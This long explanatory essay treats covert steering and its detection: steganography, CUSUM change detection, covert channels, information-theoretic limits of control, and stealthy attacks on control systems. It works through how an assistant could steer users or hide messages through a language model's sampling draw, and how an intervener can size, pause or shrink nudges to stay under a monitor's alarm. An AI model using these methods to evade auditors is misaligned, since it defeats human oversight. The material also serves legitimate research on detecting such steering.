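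Perfect steganography lets an intervener decide which outcome occurs on which occasion, but not how often each outcome occurs. Suppose one user in a hundred is a restaurant critic. The assistant can identify critics from the conversation, but the auditor's log contains only the answers. The assistant sends every critic to A and everyone else to A about 49.5% of the time. If critics turn up at random, the log looks exactly like a million fair coin tosses. All 10,000 critics go to A instead of about 5,000, and no test of the log can reveal it. But A gets no more customers in total, and its chance of winning a majority hasn't changed. An auditor who obtained a list of the critics would see the pattern immediately.

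The intervener must be able to replace the natural variation, not merely add to it. As Bash and colleagues point out in *Hiding Information in Noise*, a radio sender who knows the statistics of the watcher's noise perfectly still increases the total power by transmitting. The sender would have to control the source of the noise, as in a simple case from Sobers and colleagues, where a cooperating jammer turns its noise down when the sender starts and up again when the sender stops. Knowing the disturbances in advance can also be enough. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied channels with a randomly changing state and found that in some of them, including one with Gaussian noise, the sender can hide a message of length proportional to *n* only if they know the state. Such a sender can cancel part of the disturbance and put a signal in its place.

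*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) uses geometry to study how often a sender can imitate silence without such help. Suppose the watcher's detector gives only a yes or a no, and the sender has three signals that produce a yes with probability 20%, 50% and 80%. If the 50% signal counts as silence, the sender can use the other two equally often and the watcher will see no difference. A receiver with the same kind of detector could still get about 0.28 bits per use, or 280,000 bits in a million uses. If the 20% signal counts as silence, no mixture of the other two can imitate it, because both produce a yes more often.

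ZivariFard and colleagues show that imitation becomes easier as the number of signals the sender can choose from grows relative to the number of distinct readings the watcher can get. By the same reasoning, an assistant with many ways to act has an advantage over an auditor who records only A or B. If the auditor also records the wording, the time taken and the kind of customer, the assistant has to reproduce the relationships that all of these would have if it were honest.

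### Can anyone know the baseline exactly?

An intervener who has to learn the baseline from examples will get it slightly wrong. If the baseline has *k* independent unknown parameters and the intervener estimates them from *m* examples, the resulting divergence over *n* occasions is on average about

*kn*/(2*m*).

An intervener with one unknown parameter to estimate needs four million examples to imitate a million answers with a divergence of 0.125 nats. With a thousand unknown parameters, it needs four billion. These estimates assume that the watcher knows the baseline perfectly and that the intervener has the right kind of model.

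The formula also shows how a sender could escape the square-root law without perfect knowledge. If the number of examples grows in proportion to *n*, the divergence stays constant while the hidden message grows with *n*. Bash and colleagues report that Craver and Yu reached a similar conclusion in 2010 for a sender who keeps improving a model of the cover as the cover gets longer.

Ker (2010) observes in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* that theorists often don't say who knows the cover's statistics. Ker analyses a watcher whose knowledge is also imperfect and finds a limit parallel to the square-root law, so a watcher can impose such a limit without perfect knowledge.

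Language models are unusual because their baseline is partly explicit. At each step, the software calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Whoever controls the draw knows these probabilities exactly and can replace the random numbers behind it with other random-looking numbers, leaving the probabilities unchanged. The undetectable watermarks described earlier rely on this. Someone who tampered with the draw could therefore hide messages in the text, or decide which users get which of the model's normal answers, without changing how often each answer appears.

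A model that steers through its own choices is in a weaker position because it may not have fine control over its own probabilities. Most of the models Betley and colleagues tested failed to pick evenly between two activities. But they weren't trying to hide anything, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could imitate an honest baseline if it tried. The operator can also prevent tampering with the draw by supplying and recording the random numbers. An auditor with the same model and numbers can then recompute individual answers instead of relying on how often each one appears.

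## How long can steering continue before it is detected?

So far the watcher has tested a finished record once. Many watchers instead check continually, because they want to stop an intervention while it is happening. They can't just repeat the same test, because a random running total eventually strays past any fixed number of natural standard deviations. An auditor who tested the restaurant assistant's running total after every answer, each time at a 5% false-alarm rate, would eventually accuse even an honest assistant.

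Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. They judge a watcher by the average time between false alarms when nobody intervenes and the average delay between the start of an intervention and the alarm.

### The CUSUM procedure

The first methods came from factory quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe Walter Shewhart's early rule, which raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It ignores all earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to notice small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

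1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each observation, add its log-likelihood ratio in favour of intervention. If the watcher is looking for a nudge of 0.1 standard deviations, an observation *x* standard deviations above its usual mean adds 0.1*x* − 0.005.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

Before any reset, each observation lowers the score by an average of 0.005 when nobody intervenes and raises it by the same amount with a nudge of 0.1. The reset matters because steering may begin late. Without it, a million unsteered observations would lower the score to about −5,000, and the intervener could then steer for another million before the score returned to zero.

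Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show a simulated series in which a change of 0.1 begins at observation 500. The change is not visible in a plot of the data, but a CUSUM procedure with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 observations after the change began. A threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at observation 112. Even a threshold of 2 is low, because it gives a false alarm about once every thousand observations.

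### How long the alarm takes

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is about

ln *γ* / *D*,

where *γ* is the average number of observations between false alarms and *D* is the KL divergence per observation. He measured the delay in the worst case, over all starting times and all earlier data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. CUSUM achieves the limit, and George Moustakides later proved that no other procedure with the same *γ* has a shorter worst-case delay.

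*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that in this formula, *D* is the average evidence each observation supplies, in nats, and ln *γ* is the amount the watcher must collect before raising an alarm. The paper covers detecting when a language model starts making things up, and estimates that the signal it uses supplies about 3.5 nats per token. A nudge of 0.1 supplies only 0.005 nats per observation.

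Suppose the watcher accepts one false alarm per million observations, so ln *γ* is 13.8. Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 2,760 observations for a nudge of 0.1 and 276,000 for a nudge of 0.01. Over these delays, the larger nudge moves the total by 276 and the smaller one by 2,760. The natural standard deviation of the total is also ten times as large after the longer delay, so both shifts equal about 5.3 natural standard deviations.

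These delays are overestimates, because the formula holds in the limit where the nudge stays fixed and false alarms become ever rarer. Exact formulas exist for a process that the watcher observes continuously, and they are very accurate for small nudges. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses them to study an intervener who knows *γ* and chooses the nudge accordingly. The table applies these formulas to a watcher who has tuned the CUSUM to the actual nudge.

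| Nudge (standard deviations) | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the exact formula | Total shift before the alarm | Shift in natural standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,760 | 1,500 | 150 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 276,000 | 60,500 | 605 | 2.5 |
| 0.003 | 3.1 million | 256,000 | 767 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 28 million | 564,000 | 564 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 billion | 936,000 | 94 | 0.10 |

For the restaurant assistant, a nudge of 0.1 standard deviations means choosing A 55% of the time, and one of 0.01 means 50.5%.

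Lorden's formula clearly fails in the last three rows, where the delay it gives is longer than the average wait for a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves a corrected version for small nudges, in which ln(*γD*) replaces ln *γ* as long as *γD* is large. The correction is needed because weak evidence changes the score so slowly that, over a million observations, the score has far fewer than a million separate chances of reaching the threshold by accident.

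The total shift before an alarm is largest, at about 770, when the nudge is roughly 0.003. Larger nudges trigger the alarm too soon, and smaller ones achieve too little before a false alarm occurs. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley show that the best nudge shrinks as 1/√*γ* and the largest total grows as √*γ*, where *γ* is the time between false alarms. The square-root law therefore holds here too, with *γ* in place of the length of the record. The watcher must accept four times as many false alarms to halve the total shift an intervener can achieve before an alarm.

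A watcher who investigates an alarm, finds nothing and starts over discards evidence. A nudge of 0.001 would cause alarms about every 564,000 observations instead of every million, and each one would look like an ordinary false alarm. But after 100 million observations, the total would be 10 natural standard deviations too high, and anyone who had kept the data would see that.

### Repeated and one-off events

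The same arithmetic applies to steered events, such as close votes. Suppose an intervener raises the chance of a favoured result from 50% to 60%. As with the biased coin, each event adds 0.020 nats of evidence on average, so it takes about 150 events to reach a typical likelihood ratio of 20.

| Chance of the favoured result | Occasions for a typical likelihood ratio of 20 | Extra favourable results by then |
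|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,000 | 150 |
| 55% | 600 | 30 |
| 60% | 150 | 15 |
| 75% | 23 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 |

If a country holds a national election every four years, steering 150 of them would take 600 years. Someone who steered 150 independent local contests would leave as much evidence in a single day if they were all held on the same date.

Even complete control of one evenly balanced event yields a likelihood ratio of only 2, because the event had a 50% chance of going that way anyway. A watcher therefore can't learn much from the result of a single steered election, but might learn more from the individual ballots or from how the campaign was run. Five evenly balanced events in a row, all fully controlled, give a ratio of 32.

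If the watcher initially thought there was a 1% chance of steering, a ratio of 20 raises this to only about 17%. A ratio of 20 is also just the typical value. After 150 occasions at 60%, there is about a one in ten chance that the evidence favours innocence.

### Staying hidden for ever

Any constant nudge can eventually be detected, so an intervener who wants to stay hidden indefinitely must make its nudges shrink. How fast they must shrink follows from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 about two infinite series of independent observations. Either a watcher with the whole series can tell them apart with certainty, or the watcher can never rule out either one. Larry Shepp applied this to nudges in 1965. As *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) states the result, for noise with a suitably smooth distribution, doubt remains exactly when the squares of the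 nudges have a finite sum.

For normal noise with standard deviation 1, the total KL divergence is half that sum. If the sum is 0.25, the divergence never exceeds 0.125 nats, and a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate never has more than a 13% chance of detecting the steering, however long the watcher waits. If the sum is finite but large, steering can still be easy to detect.

The total shift can still grow without limit. If the *k*-th nudge is 0.39/*k*, the squares add up to 0.25, but the nudges add up to about 0.39 times the logarithm of the number of observations. This growth is extremely slow, and the total grows faster if the nudges shrink more slowly.

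| *k*-th nudge | Do the squares have a finite sum? | Total shift after a million observations | Total shift after a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39/*k* | yes | 5.6 | 11 |
| 0.21/*k*^0.6 | yes | 130 | 33,000 |
| 0.25/√*k* | no | 500 | 500,000 |

The natural standard deviation of the total is 1,000 after a million observations and a million after a trillion. Whenever the squares have a finite sum, the shift approaches zero relative to that standard deviation, because the intervener must always save some of its permitted divergence for later. The shift's effect on who wins an even contest therefore approaches zero too.

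In practice, the theorem's dividing line matters less than it seems. Nudging the *k*th observation by 0.25/√*k* keeps the total half a natural standard deviation too high. This breaks Kakutani's condition, so a watcher will eventually be sure of the steering. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations and is still below 0.9 nats after a trillion of them. A watcher would need around 10^62 observations for a 91% chance of detection.

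The condition is also looser when the watcher doesn't know the direction of each nudge, as with the secretly owned restaurants. If the directions look random, only the sum of the nudges' fourth powers has to be finite, instead of the sum of their squares. The *k*-th nudge can then be proportional to 1/*k*^0.3, and the combined sales of the intervener's restaurants rise by a growing number of natural standard deviations.

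### Drifting baselines

All these delays hold only if the baseline stays the same. CUSUM is very sensitive to changes in the baseline because it detects small, lasting shifts whatever their cause. If customers' tastes shift by 0.05 standard deviations without any steering, the score no longer tends to fall, and the watcher who looks for nudges of 0.1 standard deviations gets a false alarm about every 7,300 observations instead of the expected one per million.

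Xie and colleagues describe a robust approach, in which the watcher specifies a range of innocent baselines and tests against the one that is hardest to distinguish from an intervention. If the watcher allows for innocent shifts of up to 0.05, detecting a nudge of 0.1 takes about 4,900 observations instead of 1,500. An intervener who keeps the nudge below 0.05 causes no more alarms than the watcher already accepts, and so can continue indefinitely. Re-estimating the baseline from recent data has a similar weakness, because a nudge that grows slowly enough is absorbed into the baseline.

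### Many data streams at once

Suppose the watcher runs a separate CUSUM for each of 10,000 towns. If each CUSUM gives a false alarm once per million observations, there will be a false alarm in some town about every 100 time steps. To reduce the overall rate to one per million steps, the watcher has to allow each town only one per ten billion. If the intervener steers just one town, the detection delay then rises from 1,500 steps to about 3,300 for a nudge of 0.1, and from 60,500 to about 242,000 for a nudge of 0.01.

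An intervener who steers every town in the same direction gets no such protection. Nudges of 0.001 in all 10,000 towns shift the combined total by 0.1 of its standard deviation at each step, so a watcher who tests that total will notice after about 1,500 steps. The fastest detection method depends on how many streams are affected, which the watcher may not know. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams, keeping the total divergence per step constant. Methods that discount weak evidence from individual streams were fastest when the change affected one stream, but lost their advantage as it affected more.

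An alarm also has to be reliable enough to act on. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any procedure with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise a false one. A watcher who wants at most a 5% chance of ever making a false accusation can use a different kind of score, but then needs more evidence to detect steering that starts late. With one of their scoring rules, detecting a nudge of 0.1 that starts at the millionth observation could take about 31 nats of evidence, or 6,100 observations.

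### Stopping and restarting

An intervener can also stop before being detected. A nudge of 0.1 that lasts for 500 observations moves their total by 2.2 natural standard deviations, but a watcher who needs 1,500 observations on average to detect it would usually miss it. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues that, for such temporary changes, watchers should maximise the probability of detection within a fixed time rather than minimise the average delay.

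Once the intervener stops, the score drifts back towards zero, and the intervener can start again. If it applies a nudge of 0.1 in short spells that make up a quarter of the time, the CUSUM tuned to 0.1 takes about 52,000 observations to raise an alarm. By then the total has moved by 1,300, compared with 150 if the nudge were continuous. But the average nudge is 0.025, and a CUSUM tuned to that size would raise the alarm after about 15,000 observations.

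The watcher can run several CUSUMs side by side, each tuned to a different size, so it doesn't have to guess the right one. If it runs ten, each allowed one false alarm per ten million observations, the one tuned to 0.025 would detect the intermittent steering after about 23,000 observations.

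## Can a few hidden bits have a large effect?

The square-root law limits how many bits a sender can hide, but a short message can matter more than a long one. The 204 bits that the radio sender could hide in a million transmissions are enough to reveal three 64-bit encryption keys, and whoever holds a key can read everything it protects. Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. They can rarely close every path by which a program might leak secrets, so they have to decide how much leakage to accept.

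### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to keep it from the program's owner. Even if the program is forbidden to write files or send messages, it could encode some of the data in the amount of the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to at most tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be much harder.

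The program could also signal by changing how heavily it loads the computer. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get information through reliably if the program has any effect on the load, however small. He called paths like this, which nobody intended for communication, *covert channels*. The customer generally sees no sign of a leak, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence.

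Lampson's full solution was to let the customer decide everything that the program puts into these channels. The customer would work out the bill, and the service could accept or reject it. To make the computer's load match the customer's choice, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate spurious activity. Because this could take a lot of computing resources, Lampson suggested limiting the channels' capacity instead when the customer can accept some leakage.

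*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Department of Defense's 1985 "Orange Book" of security criteria, classes a leak of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treats leaks of less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

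Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, objected that no specific policy justified these numbers, and that the right limit depends on what the system protects. If a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each of about two million bits, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2% of them in an hour, and an audit would probably notice such long use. Gligor considered this threat negligible. But if a system holds a 64-bit key that might stay in use for eight hours, a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak the key in under 11 minutes. For that system Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, five million times lower than the rate acceptable for the images.

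### Channels with zero capacity

Even a capacity of zero doesn't make a system safe. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that takes one clock tick to send the first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero, but the channel still delivers any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another example in the paper also has zero capacity, although it carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

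Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. It specifies how much leakage the system's owners will tolerate in terms of a message's length, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. For example, the owners might accept the leak of a ten-bit message if it takes a week but not if it takes a second.

Designers can't keep reducing capacity, because doing so usually lowers performance. One of Moskowitz and Kang's examples is a database in which an update succeeds only if all 15 users agree to it. A user with access to secrets can signal to a user without access by refusing. The system can hide these refusals by making every user refuse at random some of the time, but this also blocks honest updates.

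| Random refusals by each user | Channel capacity (bits per attempted update) | Average attempts per successful honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

At 30% the database is almost unusable, and a patient user could still leak a bit every 200 attempts or so.

### The strategic confinement argument

A leaked key does so much harm because somebody chose to leak the key and not 64 other bits. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, builds a general argument on this choice. It starts from Lampson's customer, service and owner and adds four premises:

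1. The customer can't remove the channel. She can't work out the bill herself, and can check only that it looks plausible. The one guarantee she has left is an upper limit on the leaked information, equal to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages.
2. The service and the owner are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other will send or understand.
3. They share enough background knowledge to settle on the same fact without discussing it, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.
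4. Some short fact about the data would do great harm if it leaked, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

The service then only has to send the answer, which may take a single bit, without using the channel to explain which fact it is reporting. A low limit on leaked information therefore doesn't guarantee a low limit on harm.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that the limit on information is still correct. What fails is the step from little information to little harm, and that step becomes valid again under at least one of three conditions:

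- The sender isn't strategic. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to some arbitrary fragment of the record.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to state it.

Ordinary reductions in capacity often satisfy the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with the satellite images, but rarely when the harm depends on one fact. If 1% of customers have a certain diagnosis, the entropy of that fact is only about 0.08 bits per customer. Reducing capacity to just below the entropy also leaves much of the harm in place. A channel that flips 11% of its bits has a capacity of 0.5 bits, half the entropy of an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact, but a receiver who believed its output would still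 be right 89% of the time. Schroeder de Witt therefore says the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

The argument is conceptual, and parts of it are old. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers on information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an adversary instead of just counting bits. In the new argument, the communicating parties pick the most damaging fact. Schroeder de Witt thinks AI agents fit the premises far better than ordinary programs, since they can reason strategically and nobody can fully specify how they will behave. The third premise looks the most doubtful for agents that have never dealt with each other. An intervener who controls both the sender and the receiver doesn't need it, because those two can agree on the fact in advance.

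### From messages to control

An intervener can also use hidden bits to control events. Gligor describes a payments program with hidden code that prints unauthorised cheques. The code takes its instructions through a covert channel from a user with no authority over payments. One bit is enough to signal whether to print a cheque, whatever the amount.

Suppose a lottery uses ten fair coin tosses to pick one of 1,024 candidates. Someone who secretly controls one toss can double a candidate's chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, and someone who controls all ten can choose the winner. In general, controlling *k* fair tosses can multiply an event's probability by at most 2^*k*, because honest tosses would have matched the chosen results once in 2^*k* times anyway. Selecting one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes therefore takes control of ten tosses, or ten bits. Deciding a tied committee vote that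 is settled by a coin toss takes only one bit, because each result already had a 50% chance.

The number of bits measures how unlikely the outcome was, not how much it matters. The ten-bit lottery might award a small prize, while the committee's one-bit decision might determine whether two large companies merge. The number of bits better indicates how much evidence is left behind. A watcher who suspected the target in advance would get a likelihood ratio of 1,024 from the lottery but only 2 from the committee, however important its decision.

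The factor of 2^*k* applies only if an honest program's bits would have been random. If an honest program would have stayed silent, a single message could cause something that would otherwise never have happened, but a watcher who saw the message would know at once that something was wrong.

### Information needed for control

The lottery's intervener knew what each toss would do. Often a controller first has to find out what state the system is in. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much this information can help:

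reduction in uncertainty ≤ largest reduction possible without looking + information gathered by looking.

All three quantities are in bits, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the system's state. Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, the light remains equally likely to be on or off whether or not it flips the switch. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the light is off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. A controller with a button that always turns the light off wouldn't need to look. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a forum post that explains the theorem, compares earplugs, which block sound without measuring it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which have to measure the sound to cancel it.

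Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, rearranges the inequality to give the minimum information a controller must gather to achieve a given result. Some systems also create uncertainty of their own. If every available action doubles the range of possible states at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

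The theorem limits the total extra uncertainty that information can remove. It does not limit the contribution of each bit, although people often summarise it as "one bit of information removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty". In the forum post's example, a computer picks five random bits, and a player then enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs five zeros, and otherwise it outputs the bits it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible, and may see some of the bits before guessing.

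| Bits the player sees | Uncertainty of the output (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The first bit removes only 0.09 bits of uncertainty and the fifth removes 2.83, but the theorem still holds. Without looking, the player could remove at most one bit, and would do so if the computer's string were equally likely to be all zeros or all ones and the player guessed all ones. With five bits of information, the limit is therefore six bits, and the player removes five.

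The theorem covers a single step of control and concerns only uncertainty. A perfectly predictable system can still be in the wrong state, and Touchette and Lloyd themselves call the ability to limit entropy only a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

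### Bits of optimization

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked on the same forum how many "bits of optimization" one bit of observation can add. A controller that can reliably bring about whichever of 1,024 outcomes somebody names has ten bits of optimization. Wentworth conjectured that each observed bit could add at most one more bit of optimization.

A hypothetical machine with a password is a counterexample. It obeys a million-bit instruction if the correct 50-bit password comes with it, and otherwise does nothing. A controller that has to guess the password almost always fails, and achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimization on average. A controller that knows the password achieves a million bits, so 50 bits of information can add about a million bits of optimization.

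This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because its first term is the largest entropy reduction a controller can achieve without observing the system, from *any* starting distribution. That includes the case where the machine's password happens to be the one the controller always enters. This case alone makes the first term about a million bits, so the theorem barely limits how much knowing the password can help.

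Locks are designed so that a few bits can have a large effect. Most natural systems probably don't work this way, but passwords, signatures and authorisation codes do, and they give access to much of what people most want to protect.

### When capacity is a good measure of leverage

Capacity is a good guide to leverage when the effects of the bits add up and no bit matters much more than the others. An intervener who controls ten of the restaurant assistant's million coin tosses can gain chain A five customers on average, and one who controls 1,000 can gain it 500. In such cases, leverage is at most the number of bits multiplied by the largest effect of any one bit. The satellite images are similar, as long as no image is worth much more than the rest.

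A channel's capacity is a poor guide to its effect when a few bits can break an important tie, unlock something larger or reveal the one fact that matters. Cutting a channel from 1,000 bits to 100 doesn't stop an intervener who needs only 64. A designer who relies on a capacity limit must therefore also limit what a few bits can do, for instance by requiring a second person to approve large payments. Replacing keys frequently also helps. At Gligor's limit of 0.002 bits per second, a 64-bit key takes almost nine hours to leak, so a key that expires with an eight-hour session stops working before it has fully leaked.

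## Can a system be steered through feedback without the control showing?

In most of the examples so far, a nudge changed one observation and left later ones alone. But many systems carry part of their present state into the future, so a nudge has lasting effects. An intervener can also look at the state before deciding how to nudge, as a thermostat measures the temperature before switching the heating on or off. Engineers call this feedback. Amihood and Cohen (2022), in *Covertly Controlling a Linear System*, asked whether anyone can control a system in this way unnoticed. They used one of the simplest systems with a memory, the first-order autoregressive system:

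next state = *a* × present state + random shock − nudge.

The state might be how far chain A's daily sales are above their usual level, and *a* the fraction of today's excess that carries over to tomorrow because some customers return. If *a* is between −1 and 1, disturbances die away and the system is stable. If *a* is above 1 or below −1, they grow without limit. The watcher sees every state exactly and knows *a*, the distribution of the shocks and the rule the controller would use, but doesn't know whether anyone is using that rule.

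Memory amplifies both nudges and natural shocks. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and the intervener raises sales by 0.1 shock standard deviations every day for 25 days. The nudges accumulate to 0.93 shock standard deviations, but the natural standard deviation of sales is 2.3 in the same units, so the nudges shift sales by only 0.4 natural standard deviations.

Memory does not hide the nudges either. The watcher can subtract *a* times each state from the next one, which leaves only the shock and the nudge. If the shocks are normally distributed, a nudge therefore leaves the same evidence as it would in a system without memory, whether the intervener fixed it in advance or chose it after looking at the state. The 25 nudges leave 0.125 nats of evidence, which limits the shift to at most 0.5 under the fluctuation-response inequality.

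### Stabilising an unstable system

Amihood and Cohen prove that nobody can covertly stabilise an unstable system against this watcher. The watcher only has to wait until an uncontrolled system would almost certainly have run away, then look at the state once. If the state is still small, the watcher concludes that someone is controlling the system, just as we would conclude that something is holding up a pencil that stays balanced on its tip.

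Suppose *a* is 1.1, the shocks are normal with standard deviation 1, and the controller keeps the average squared state below 10. After 49 steps, an uncontrolled system would typically be about 230 away from zero. If the watcher reports control whenever the state is within 14 of zero at that point, its false-alarm and missed-detection rates add up to at most 0.1. With noisier measurements of the state, the watcher could reach the same error rates by waiting longer.

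The controller can't avoid this by nudging more cleverly, because the stability it wants is itself the evidence.

### Controlling with one bit per step

A stable system doesn't need control to remain stable, but someone might still want to keep it within narrower limits. Amihood and Cohen consider a controller that receives one bit per step, indicating whether the state is above or below zero, and then pushes the state towards zero by a fixed amount. They assume the shocks never exceed a maximum size.

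If *a* is 0.5 and the shocks are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the state can naturally reach 2 in either direction. With a push of one third at every step, the controller keeps it within 1.33. The watcher subtracts the carry-over and averages the squares of the remainders, which gives 0.33 without control and 0.44 with it. By Amihood and Cohen's formula, the watcher needs about 1,000 observations to bring the sum of its error rates down to 0.1. In this example, the watcher could detect the control much sooner by looking for a remainder larger than 1 in size, which chance alone never produces. One push in six produces such a remainder, so the watcher would have proof after about six steps on average.

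In an earlier version of the paper, Amihood and Cohen also let the watcher observe the control signal through a noisy channel. The watcher again eventually detects the one-bit controller.

These results apply to a controller that pushes hard at every step, so they don't show that one bit is always too little. With normal shocks, a one-bit controller could stay hidden for a long time by pushing very gently, but it would be less efficient than a controller that measured the exact state. The best way to slightly reduce the variance of a stable system is to push in proportion to the state. A controller that receives only the state's sign has to push equally hard when the state is near zero, where pushing achieves little, so it leaves about 57% more evidence for the same reduction.

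### Changing or resetting the memory

A controller that sees the exact state can secretly replace *a* with a larger value *b* by adding (*b* − *a*) times the present state at each step. The system then remembers more and fluctuates more. Amihood and Cohen prove that with normal shocks this can stay covert under two conditions:

- The watcher sees fewer than 2*b*/(*b* − *a*) observations.
- The variance of the state grows by less than a factor of exp(4*ε*²), where 1 − *ε* is the lowest sum of error rates the controller will accept.

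If the error rates must add up to at least 0.9, the variance can grow by at most 4%. For example, a controller could raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.52 for up to 51 observations, which would make the typical fluctuation 1.4% larger.

The limit on the number of observations matters because the evidence keeps accumulating. For a long record of *n* observations, the KL divergence is about

*n*(*b* − *a*)²/(2(1 − *a*²)).

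After 10,000 observations, changing *a* from 0.5 to 0.52 produces a divergence of about 2.7 nats, and the watcher would usually notice the change. To keep the divergence fixed as the number of observations *n* grows, the change in *a* has to shrink as 1/√*n*, as nudges to a total do.

With a single reset, the controller instead makes the system forget its present state by replacing it once with a random draw from the states it normally visits. This breaks one link between neighbouring observations and leaves a divergence of at most ½ ln(1/(1 − *a*²)), however long the watcher looks and even if it knows when the reset might have happened. The theorem guarantees that the watcher's error rates add up to at least 0.9 only if *a* is below about 0.2, which means the system had little memory to lose. Amihood and Cohen also give a simple test that lets a watcher who knows the time of the reset get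 the sum down to 0.1, but only if *a* is at least 0.999. Neither guarantee covers the values of *a* between about 0.2 and 0.999.

The calculation also assumes that the state just before the reset is typical. A controller would more likely reset the system when the state was extreme, which is easier to detect. With *a* at 0.2, a reset from three natural standard deviations above the mean leaves about 0.18 nats of evidence, compared with 0.02 for a typical state.

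Amihood and Cohen conclude that covert control involves a three-way trade-off between how much information the controller gathers, how well it controls the system, and how well it hides. A covert radio sender trades only the length of the message against the risk of detection. Amihood and Cohen have studied only the two extremes, one bit per step and exact knowledge, and nobody has yet worked out the whole trade-off. They cite an earlier result that, even without any need to hide, stabilising an unstable system with a positive *a* takes a choice of at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different signals per step. Two signals are therefore enough when *a* is 1.5, but six are needed when *a* is 5.

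### Making a controller perform badly

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* considers an intervener who only wants to make somebody else's controller work badly. The controller estimates the state with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts each sensor reading from the earlier ones and uses the error to correct its estimate. The intervener secretly replaces the controller's commands, and the watcher may apply any test to the readings.

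The paper calls an attack strictly stealthy if its KL divergence is zero, the same standard as perfect steganography. It calls an attack *ε*-stealthy if a watcher with a fixed detection rate can't reduce its false-alarm rate faster than about exp(−*εk*) over *k* steps. Apart from technical conditions, this means the divergence is at most *ε* nats per step. An *ε*-stealthy attack can still be easy to detect, because the evidence can reach *εk* nats after *k* steps.

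Take a state that drifts at random, with a shock of variance 0.5 at each step, and a sensor whose noise has variance 1. Without interference, the filter's predictions of the state have an error variance of 1, and its predictions of the readings have an error variance of 2. The intervener does most damage by multiplying the second variance by a factor *r* while keeping the errors normal and independent of one another. Correlated errors would give the watcher extra evidence. The largest factor allowed is the solution above 1 of

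*r* − 1 − ln *r* = 2*ε*,

and the error variance for the state becomes 1 + 2(*r* − 1).

| Permitted *ε* (nats per step) | Factor *r* | Error variance for the state | Steps until the evidence reaches 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 200 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 8.0 | 2 |

For small *ε*, the extra error grows with the square root of *ε*. An intervener who wants to keep the total divergence at 0.02 nats over *n* steps must set *ε* to 0.02/*n*. The squared errors then add up to about 4√(0.02*n*) more than usual, so the square-root law holds for sabotage too. Over a million steps, the excess is about 570, on top of the usual million.

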